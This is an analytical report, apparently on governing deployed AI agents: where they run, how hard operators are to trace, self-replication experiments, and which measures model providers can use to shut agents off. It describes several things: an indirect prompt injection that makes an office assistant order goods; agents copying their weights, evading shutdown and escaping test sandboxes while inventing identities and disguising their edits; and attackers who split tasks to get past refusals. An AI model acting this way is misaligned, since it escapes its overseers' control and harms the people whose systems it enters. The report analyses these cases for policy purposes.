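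Broader totals include much besides agents. Censys counted 267,915 addresses with exposed AI software in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 the previous October. Of the 44 products it searched for, the largest was n8n, with 113,926 machines. People use n8n to connect agents to other services, but it is a general tool for automating office work, and a machine that runs it may have no agent. The total also depends on what Censys counts as a match. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) gave a total of over 294,000, about a tenth higher than the final report, even though it covered one fewer product.

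Counting accounts instead of machines can also mislead, because not every account belongs to an agent. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January, and within days people said it had hundreds of thousands of members. In an interview with Fortune (2026), George Chalhoub of University College London referred to 770,000 "toy agents" and said some of the activity was faked. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined the site to see what its members would reveal. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* concludes that there is no easy way to tell what share of the accounts are agents, people pretending to be agents, or spam bots.

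### How the agents divide among the four arrangements

These figures don't show how many agents fall into each of arrangements A to D. A scan can recognise the harness from outside, but it can't detect the harness's outgoing calls to a model. An exposed OpenClaw panel on a rented server could belong to arrangement B, where the harness calls Claude or GPT, or to arrangement C, where it calls an open-weight model on the same server. Agents that a lab runs for its customers, as in A, don't appear at all, because customers reach them through the lab's own website or app.

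Data on model traffic can fill part of the gap. A company that passes customers' calls on to many models can work out what share goes to open-weight ones. That share covers only the company's own customers, who may differ from other users, and it leaves out D, where no outside company handles the call. It also measures calls rather than agents, and one programming agent might make thousands of calls in a day while the assistant that orders toner makes a dozen. Some calls to open-weight models also go to the developer's own servers, so a high share would not prove that most operators could keep their agents running without a provider.

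*Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the first edition of the AI Agent Index, for which Kolt and researchers at several universities collected 33 kinds of information about 67 agents. They used public documents and correspondence with the developers. About 67% of the developers were in the United States and 12% in China, and 73% were companies. Most published code and documentation, but fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

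That edition is from early 2025, before OpenClaw existed, so its percentages describe an early market. The Index also counts each product once, whether it has one user or a million. A regulator can use it to decide which companies to question about their safety tests, but not to find out where those companies' agents are running or who started them. The low disclosure rates can also make tracing harder, because an investigator who wants to know how an agent usually fails may find no published evaluation.

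### Why it is hard to find who is behind an agent

No general register of running agents exists. China came close to creating one for a small group of operators in March 2026, when it restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state-run companies. According to CyberDesserts, the authorities also told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. This approach relied on employers' authority over their staff, and there is no equivalent for a hobbyist with a rented server.

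Even with a register, someone would have to decide what to list, since a single agent can combine products from several firms and countries. CrowdStrike, a security company, investigated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker used ARTEX. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes a Chinese harness with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as its main model, alongside Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok. No one company could have seen the whole operation. CrowdStrike found it partly because the attacker made a mistake that a more careful operator would have avoided, leaving prompts, session histories and configuration files in folders that anyone could open.

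People also copy and rename open-source programs. ARTEX's developer took down the original code in October 2026, but others kept circulating copies, translations and rebranded versions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers the OpenClaw variants KimiClaw, ArkClaw, QClaw, AutoClaw and MaxClaw, and *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that companies often build private agents from open projects like OpenClaw. A scanner that looks for OpenClaw's page title or response patterns may not recognise these variants and private agents.

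An outside service has even less information for tracing an agent. Software that visits a website usually sends a short label to identify itself, but anyone can forge the label. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* documents scanners posing as those companies' web crawlers while searching for leaked passwords and keys. An agent that works through an ordinary browser can just as easily look like a person. It logs in with its operator's real account, and SiliconANGLE notes that its harmful activity can therefore seem normal and take longer to detect.

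The network address may not identify the operator either. Censys has had this problem with industrial equipment, about 70% of which is on consumer and mobile networks. Its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that registration data for those networks often names the telephone company instead of the organisation that runs the equipment. An agent on a home connection would be hard to trace for the same reason. The telephone company presumably knows its subscriber, but a shop would usually need a court or the police to get the name.

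Agents can also stop running before anyone looks for them. A harness can start a copy to compare prices and end it a few minutes later, so a daily scan would probably miss it. If somebody complains the next week, the investigator has only whatever logs the companies and the operator kept. METR was able to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, but it no doubt helped that all the agents had run at OpenAI.

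### Tracing one misdirected purchase

Suppose a small office runs OpenClaw on a rented server, connects it to a hosted model and installs a shopping add-on written under a pseudonym. An email about printer toner arrives with hidden instructions to order forty cartridges and send them to a stranger's address. The assistant places the order and charges the office's card. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Infosecurity Magazine warns that OpenClaw's owners often do not notice it.

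Each company now has part of the story. How much it has depends on its settings and on how long it keeps its logs, but a typical division might look like this:

| Who | Records they may hold | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail company | The email, including the hidden text | Whether the assistant acted on it |
| Office, in the harness's logs | The email, the model's replies and each action | Why the model obeyed |
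| Server host | The office's account and the server's running times | What the assistant was doing |
| Model provider | The office's account, the prompts and the replies | Whether the harness carried out each reply |
| Add-on's author | The published code | How it behaved on this server |
| Shop | The order, login, delivery address and network address | The email, and whether software placed the order |
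| Card issuer | The cardholder, shop, amount and time | The goods and where they went |

The operator is easy to find here through the card issuer. It would be harder if the card were stolen or the host had not checked its customer's identity. Finding out what went wrong is difficult even in this simple case. Only the harness's logs connect the email to the order, and the office may not have kept them. If it did, somebody still has to interpret them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that, at the time of its tests, companies and academics were still working on tools to help explain why an agent had misbehaved.

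The records an investigator could find depend on the arrangement. If a lab had run the whole assistant, as in A, its servers would probably hold the email, the model's replies and the order together. In D, no host or model provider would have records, so the investigator would depend on the office's own computer.

Once the facts are known, each party has somebody else to blame, as with the unwanted plane ticket described earlier. The shop received a valid login, and the card issuer received valid card details. The model provider can object that the harness allowed a purchase without a person's approval. OpenClaw's developers gave the software away under a licence that disclaims any warranty. The office can blame the sender of the email, whom it may never find, or the author of the add-on. Suspecting the add-on's author would be reasonable, since Fortune reported that researchers had found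 14 fake OpenClaw add-ons, uploaded within days, that infected users' computers.

Several of these objections can be right at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where someone introduced its conditions. The toner failure became visible at the shop, but its conditions came from a model that follows instructions in emails and an office that gave the assistant a card without a spending limit. Kolt lists two open legal questions: how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries, and whether an agent's actions bind its user to a contract.

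### How far the agents are really distributed

Critics of regulating labs often describe deployed agents as distributed, but the word fits the machines, the operators and the models to different degrees.

The machines that scanners can see are fairly concentrated. In the search of 31 March, Tencent hosted about 14,000 instances, Alibaba about 12,000 and Baidu 5,400. Together that makes

31,400 / 63,070 ≈ 50%,

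so three Chinese companies hosted half of all the instances found. SiliconANGLE also reports heavy concentration at the major cloud and hosting companies, and in Modat's smaller sample the leading host was DigitalOcean. These figures probably exaggerate the concentration among all installations. A rented server usually has a public address, while a laptop at home is hidden behind a router, and Censys suspected that this kind of visibility bias had influenced its own finding that Alibaba hosted at least 30% of instances in January. The evidence supports the view that a few hosts could affect a large share of exposed agents, but not that they could affect most agents.

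The operators seem to be much more dispersed. SecurityScorecard found exposed panels in 76 countries, and nothing suggests that a few people ran most of them. But not all operators are private individuals. Constantinescu mentions several reports that many instances appeared to be on corporate networks, where an employer could find and remove them. One operator can also account for a great many agents, as OpenAI did in July, so a large number of agents doesn't necessarily mean many operators to regulate.

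The models come from the fewest sources. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and accounts of OpenClaw and ARTEX list the same few families, Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Grok. These accounts show which models operators can choose, but not how many operators choose each one. With hosted models, a few companies receive the calls of agents all over the world, so they could identify many of their customers. Developers have much less power over open-weight models, because operators who run their own copies don't send calls to the developer.

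## Whether agents can spread without people installing them

In every arrangement described so far, an operator starts the agent. If an agent could start copies of itself on new machines, the number of agents would no longer depend on how many people wanted one, and arresting the operator would not stop the copies. But people also use "spreading" for things that don't involve an agent copying itself.

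The spread of agents usually means that more people are installing them. This happens all the time outside tests, and it probably explains most of the rapid rise in exposed OpenClaw panels in January 2026. Each agent installed this way has an operator, at least at first.

Harmful instructions can also spread among existing agents, without creating new ones, when an agent that reads a message acts on it and sends it on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 laboratory demonstration in which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote a prompt that spread by itself among applications built on language models. Outside the laboratory, the nearest cases involve agents that got out of tests. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation left more than 70,000 messages and files for one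 another on a single board. It also describes an agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that sent files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Neither case shows a message spreading from one ordinary user's assistant to another.

Autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself, would put agents beyond their operators' control. Several research groups produced it in tests in 2026, but there appears to be no confirmed case outside a test.

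### What an agent would need

METR described this danger in 2024, calling it "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarize METR's threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent would need a copy of its weights, machines to run them on, money or stolen access to get those machines, and a way to survive attempts to remove it.

The weights are the hardest part to copy for an agent built on a hosted model, because it never handles the file. It could copy its harness, instructions and account key to a hundred machines, but every copy would still have to call the provider, which could refuse. To run without the provider, the agent would have to steal the weights from the lab. An agent built on an open-weight model already has the file on its machine or can download it. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging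 Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it.

An agent running on a hosted model can get around the barrier of private weights by installing a different model. Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models do this with Qwen, an open-weight model family. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the original agent, but not the Qwen agent it installed.

File size is not much of an obstacle. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in a little over two hours. The largest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, which the same connection could carry in about 16 minutes. Finding a machine to run the model is harder, because models of this size need one or more powerful GPUs, which few servers on the public internet have.

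Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for a single A100, a data-centre GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models. At that price, each copy would cost about $170 to $340 a week. The agent would have to earn that money or avoid the cost by taking over someone else's machine. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, people have begun experimenting with OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. An agent that makes some money for an operator is still far from reliably covering its own rent.

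Finally, the copies have to persist, because an agent that copied itself once and lost the copy the next day would not have spread. Hosting companies close accounts, owners restart or wipe their machines, and security teams look for intruders.

### Tests of the separate skills

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks, to measure these abilities one at a time. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing a model on new compute and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups in 2025. That score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it can be much higher than the chance of succeeding on any one attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time scores

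1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 50%.

Allowing an agent ten attempts may be reasonable when the task is buying a server, but it is less realistic when one clumsy attempt would alert a machine's owner.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, but two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The tasks included passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider.

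AISI nevertheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The test tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4). The models were also best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and weaker at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

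Other reviews were similarly cautious. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that show such behaviour in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or get caught. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed conflicted. The review appeared in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so it does not show what newer ones can do. It also notes that a fully realistic test would mean releasing a replicating agent on the real internet, which no responsible researcher would do.

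### Experiments that ran the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the security research lab Palisade Research published a test of the whole process from break-in to working copy. They put an agent on one machine and gave it a single instruction to break into a second machine and install a complete working model there. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate weakness. No human helped the agent, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

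| Model in control | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
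| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. They are probably the right figures for a criminal who releases an agent on purpose, since refusals were inconsistent and anyone can remove them from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. The last column is more relevant for a model acting under its normal safeguards. The newer Claude and GPT models did much better than those of a year earlier on both measures. With refusals left out, a fairly small open-weight model matched GPT-5.4.

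A copy that can't make further copies is not much of a threat, so Air and colleagues also tested chains. They took machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had successfully installed itself and set the copies to attack new targets. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, the chance of getting through all three would be

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.1%.

In practice a copy that fails can try again, and one chain of copies ran from start to finish. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports Palisade saying that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between neighbouring machines, but that shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

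Air and colleagues made the agent's task easier than it would be in practice by preparing each target, giving it a suitable GPU, leaving out the usual defences and telling the agent where to find it. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have the right hardware and can be broken into. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can install and start copies of themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could find enough machines for those copies.

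*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so patching those weaknesses stops them. Guan and colleagues built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU and works out a separate approach for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and household devices. It reached an average of 20.4 machines (62%), and in some runs it produced a seventh generation of copies. It also read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them.

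Only those copies on machines with a GPU ran the model, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, so defenders could disable several copies by finding one GPU. Guan and colleagues argue that provider controls such as refusing service are irrelevant to a worm like this, because it never calls a commercial provider. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the owners of the machines can still interrupt its spread by dividing the network into sealed sections, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. The same paper notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the worm did not try to hide, so the experiment is better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection.

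In both experiments, people told the agents to spread. The evidence on whether models would try to spread without being told to comes from contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. In another experiment, by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. These results suggest that circumstances can prompt models to try to spread, but not that models generally seek to.

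The labs' own rules now give replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release. A regulator who relied on these policies to catch a replicating model before its release might find that they don't require a delay.

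### Small models on household devices

Copies of an agent can run in fewer places if they need a data-centre GPU, and Anthropic has tested how long that limit might last. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments with cheap devices, such as the boxes that connect a television to the internet. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested.

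La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes how a single model of 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven hours, and an agent may need many times more tokens than that to find and enter a new machine.

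Zhou and Freeman tested the copying on eight simulated Android devices with no login protection. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that no other open-weight model in the study completed the sequence. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. So no open-weight model in the study is yet both small enough to fit on the boxes and able to spread.

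Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Reaching that level would only mean passing a test that the researchers call an upper bound on real success. Anthropic also competes with the developers of open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the dangers of those models. Still, malware already runs on such devices. An ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called Kimwolf has infected around two million, mostly Android TV boxes. This may be why Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

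### Copying against removal

Air and colleagues write that replicating agents would have no single off switch and that people would have to disable every copy. This is true if the aim is to get rid of them completely, but the population can shrink long before anyone has found them all. A simple model of growth shows why. Let N0 be the number of copies at the start, g the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and s the rate at which people remove copies. After a time t the number of copies is

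N(t) = N0 e^((g−s)t).

Take an invented example in which g is 10% a week and s is 12%. The difference is −2% a week, so the population halves in

ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 weeks.

If the rates are swapped, with copying at 12% and removal at 10%, the population doubles in the same 35 weeks. Whether the agents die out or take over more machines depends on which rate is higher, and a small change in either can reverse the result. Defenders need to remove copies faster than the rest can replace them, but they don't have to reach every copy at once. Securing vulnerable machines slows the copying, which helps as much as removing more copies.

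With a lead of only 2 percentage points, though, bringing 10,000 copies down to one would take about 460 weeks, or nearly nine years.

Nobody has measured g or s for a replicating agent in the wild, but older malware gives some idea of possible removal rates. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers infected by Mirai, a botnet of household devices, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, against 74% among customers who received no notice. If the removal rate was steady, s was about 18% a day with quarantine and 9.6% without.

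Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on household devices might double within days. If it doubled every five days without any removal, g would be about 13.9% a day. The population would then halve roughly every 17 days with quarantine at Mirai's rate, but double roughly every 16 days without quarantine. The five-day figure is an assumption, and an agent that could break back into a cleaned device would be harder to remove than Mirai. But on these numbers, quarantine would decide whether the agent spread, and it is an ordinary measure taken by internet providers, who neither built nor served the model.

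The formula treats both rates as fixed, but an agent that adapts might find new ways into machines as owners close the old ones, and defenders would also learn. It also assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. For example, 1,000 copies might include 950 whose number falls by 2% a week, as before, and 50 so well hidden that nobody removes them, whose number grows by 10% a week. The total would fall for about 12 weeks, and the defenders might think they were winning, but after about 22 weeks it would be back above 1,000 and still rising.

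The limited supply of machines also restricts how far agents can spread. The Decoder describes a Palisade simulation in which agents based on Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling every 53 minutes. The simulation assumed an endless supply of targets like those in the experiment, and Palisade presents it as an upper limit. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure that Air and colleagues quote. If the doubling continued that long, there would be about 10^82 copies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

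A common refinement slows the copying as machines run out. If only K machines are suitable, the growth rate becomes g(1 − N/K) − s, and when g is greater than s the population levels off at

K(1 − s/g).

With 1,000 suitable machines, a copying rate of 12% and a removal rate of 10%, the population would settle at about 167 copies. The agents would persist without taking over every machine. Zhou and Freeman seem to have something like this in mind when they advise people to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".

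### Whether "rogue" is the right word

News reports in 2026 used "rogue" more loosely than METR does, applying it to agents that broke out of tests. Techdirt counts three major incidents of this kind: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an agent in the AISI test tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and other OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board. Techdirt objects that calling this "going rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important problems. Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the hype around the Hugging Face breach is leading regulators towards the wrong fixes.

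Some of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also running the models without some of the safeguards it adds for public use. The faulty test setup can explain the break-ins without assuming that the models had aims of their own.

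Poor configuration explains less of what other agents did once they were out. In the AISI test, the agent invented several identities to win approval for its code and, when someone challenged it publicly, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. On the wiki, agents opened an account under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, not a connection someone had left open. Better supervision would probably have caught all of this sooner. But an engineer who designs a sandbox for such agents has to expect them to look for ways out and disguise what they have done, which most software doesn't do when it fails.

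The two accounts are compatible, and the choice between them mainly affects which remedies people want. Someone who sees failures of supervision will want rules on how labs contain agents, keep records and report incidents. Techdirt gives a reason to require reporting, since OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before the public did. Someone more worried about how the agents behaved may also want labs to stop building stronger ones until they can explain the behavior. Both remedies apply to labs, which is reasonable for these incidents because labs and test institutes were running the agents.

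None of the incidents amounts to rogue replication in METR's sense. The agents got out of their sandboxes, but the accounts do not describe any that set up copies of their own weights elsewhere and kept them running. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that agents are about to spread by themselves. Even if no agent has gone rogue, a person could deliberately release one that replicates. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat and point out that criminals and state-backed groups already use self-spreading malware. Every model that copied itself in their tests is free to download. The police might arrest whoever released such an agent, but its copies would keep running until someone removed them from each machine.

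## What model providers can shut off

In arrangements A and B, where an agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can stop it by not answering its calls. Providers also have several milder measures, but which ones they can use depends on what they know about the agent.

### From identity checks to withdrawal

In arrangement B, the harness sends an API key with each call, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. In arrangement A, the operator's login identifies the account. The provider therefore knows which account an agent uses, but not necessarily who controls the account or what the agent is for. The table lists the provider's options, roughly from mildest to strongest, and how each would affect the office assistant that orders printer toner.

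| Measure | Effect on the toner assistant | What the provider has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | The office must prove who it is before the assistant can start | The customer's name, and perhaps nationality or employer |
| Watch usage | None at first | The prompts and replies, over a long enough time to recognise a pattern |
| Refuse a request | One step fails, or a weaker model handles it | That this particular request is dangerous |
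| Limit the rate | It slows down, or waits until the limit resets | How much the account has used |
| Cancel a key or account | It stops until the office gets another key or connects another model | Which account to close |
| Change the terms | It continues if the office accepts the new price or conditions | What kind of customer or software makes the calls |
| Withdraw the model | It stops, along with every other agent on that model | Only which model to withdraw |

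Withdrawing a model is the strongest measure a provider can take, and it requires the least information. The provider doesn't have to distinguish good customers from bad ones, or even know which of them run agents. To refuse only the dangerous requests, it has to examine everyone's requests and judge them correctly.

Examining requests can hurt a provider's relationship with its customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this carried "real costs for us with customers". A law firm, for example, may not want its documents on another company's servers for a month.

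Refusals also affect legitimate users. Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, yet it suspected that no provider could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Instead of refusing a request, a provider can send it to a weaker model. According to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026), Anthropic later sent some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An agent can keep working after such a switch, though it may do that step less well.

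Providers routinely withdraw old models, and an agent that depends on one can stop working when they do. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not redirect requests to a newer model, so any program that still calls GPT-5 after that date will get an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop on the same day.

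For most operators the repair is small, often a change to one line of settings, but an agent without an operator has nobody to make it. If the mail assistant whose principal has died ran on GPT-5 in arrangement B, it would stop on 11 December without anyone deciding to stop it, unless its harness could switch models by itself.

### OpenClaw and the end of the flat rate

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar tools, which affected thousands of OpenClaw users at once. They had been paying between $20 and $200 a month for a subscription and letting OpenClaw call the model continuously. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change late on Friday 3 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) says it took effect on 4 April, while The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party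 tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives noon Pacific time on 5 April. Either way, users had less than two days' notice.

Anthropic made the change because of cost. It had already tightened its usage limits at busy times. The Next Web estimates that an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at Anthropic's normal prices. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, also suspected a commercial motive, and accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features before locking it out. He and an investor, Dave Morin, had tried to talk the company out of the change but only got it delayed by a week.

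Anthropic did not block OpenClaw from using Claude. Operators could carry on with an API key or with a new pay-as-you-go plan, at an estimated $0.50 to $2.00 per task. Suppose the toner assistant did ten tasks a day. Over 30 days it would cost between

10 × 30 × $0.50 = $150 and 10 × 30 × $2.00 = $600,

or 7.5 to 30 times the cheapest subscription. Some users reported increases of 10 to 50 times. Anthropic offered a credit worth one month's subscription, discounts on usage bought in advance, and refunds.

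A price rise like this discourages agents whose work isn't worth much, whether or not they are dangerous. A fraudster who makes $100 from each victim can afford $2 a task more easily than a hobbyist who wants a tidier inbox.

Some users looked for alternatives. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* mentions users who were considering running models on their own machines. There seems to be no reliable count of how many switched. The episode is good evidence that a provider can change the terms for a whole class of agents within days. It is weak evidence about what happens when a provider tries to stop them, because Anthropic wasn't trying to do that. Cherny contributed improvements to OpenClaw that made its API calls cheaper.

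### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 shortly after its launch. On 12 June 2026, the company received an order under export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

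Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider that already knew its customers' nationalities could have obeyed the same order and kept the models available to many of them.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the discovery to Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the finding narrow and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used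 those models instead. But Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, and the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge the government's case.

Agents that depended on Fable 5 would have started getting errors unless their harness could switch to another model. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not say how many agents it had affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained in service. An operator who noticed the problem could probably have had an assistant working again in minutes by switching to Opus 4.8, although a long coding job might have gone less well on the older model. An unattended agent might have stayed idle until Fable 5 returned.

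The suspension also extended to customers who bought access through another company. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* cites an editor's note from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saying that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users of Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models. Anthropic needed AWS's cooperation to cut off these customers, and AWS complied.

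On 26 June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier, a program that recognises and blocks the technique. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited longer.

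This is the clearest evidence so far that a provider can shut off a hosted model everywhere. Anthropic announced the suspension the day the order arrived and had both models off by the following evening, even though it thought the order was a mistake. The shutdown happened without a moratorium, which weakens the claim that governments can't act on a model once people are using it. That claim still holds for models whose weights people have downloaded.

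### Accounts in an espionage campaign

Anthropic acted much more selectively against an espionage campaign that it reported in November 2025. By its account, a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and then spent about ten days working out how far the campaign extended, closing accounts as it identified them and alerting affected organisations and the authorities.

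The attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude that they worked for a security company testing defences. Refusing individual requests may therefore not be enough to stop an agent. Anthropic had to connect many requests before it could see their purpose, and by then some break-ins had succeeded.

Closing the attackers' accounts did not affect other Claude users. The attackers could still open new accounts under other names or connect their harness to a different model, and Anthropic did not report where they went next. A provider normally can't follow customers it has banned, so it may never learn whether the campaign ended or moved to a competitor's model.

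### Cursor's cancelled cutoff

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor shows how a provider can use the threat of withdrawing its models. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

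OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company was withdrawing its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI added that its forthcoming Astra model made it more concerned about how customers would use its technology. By contrast, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool.

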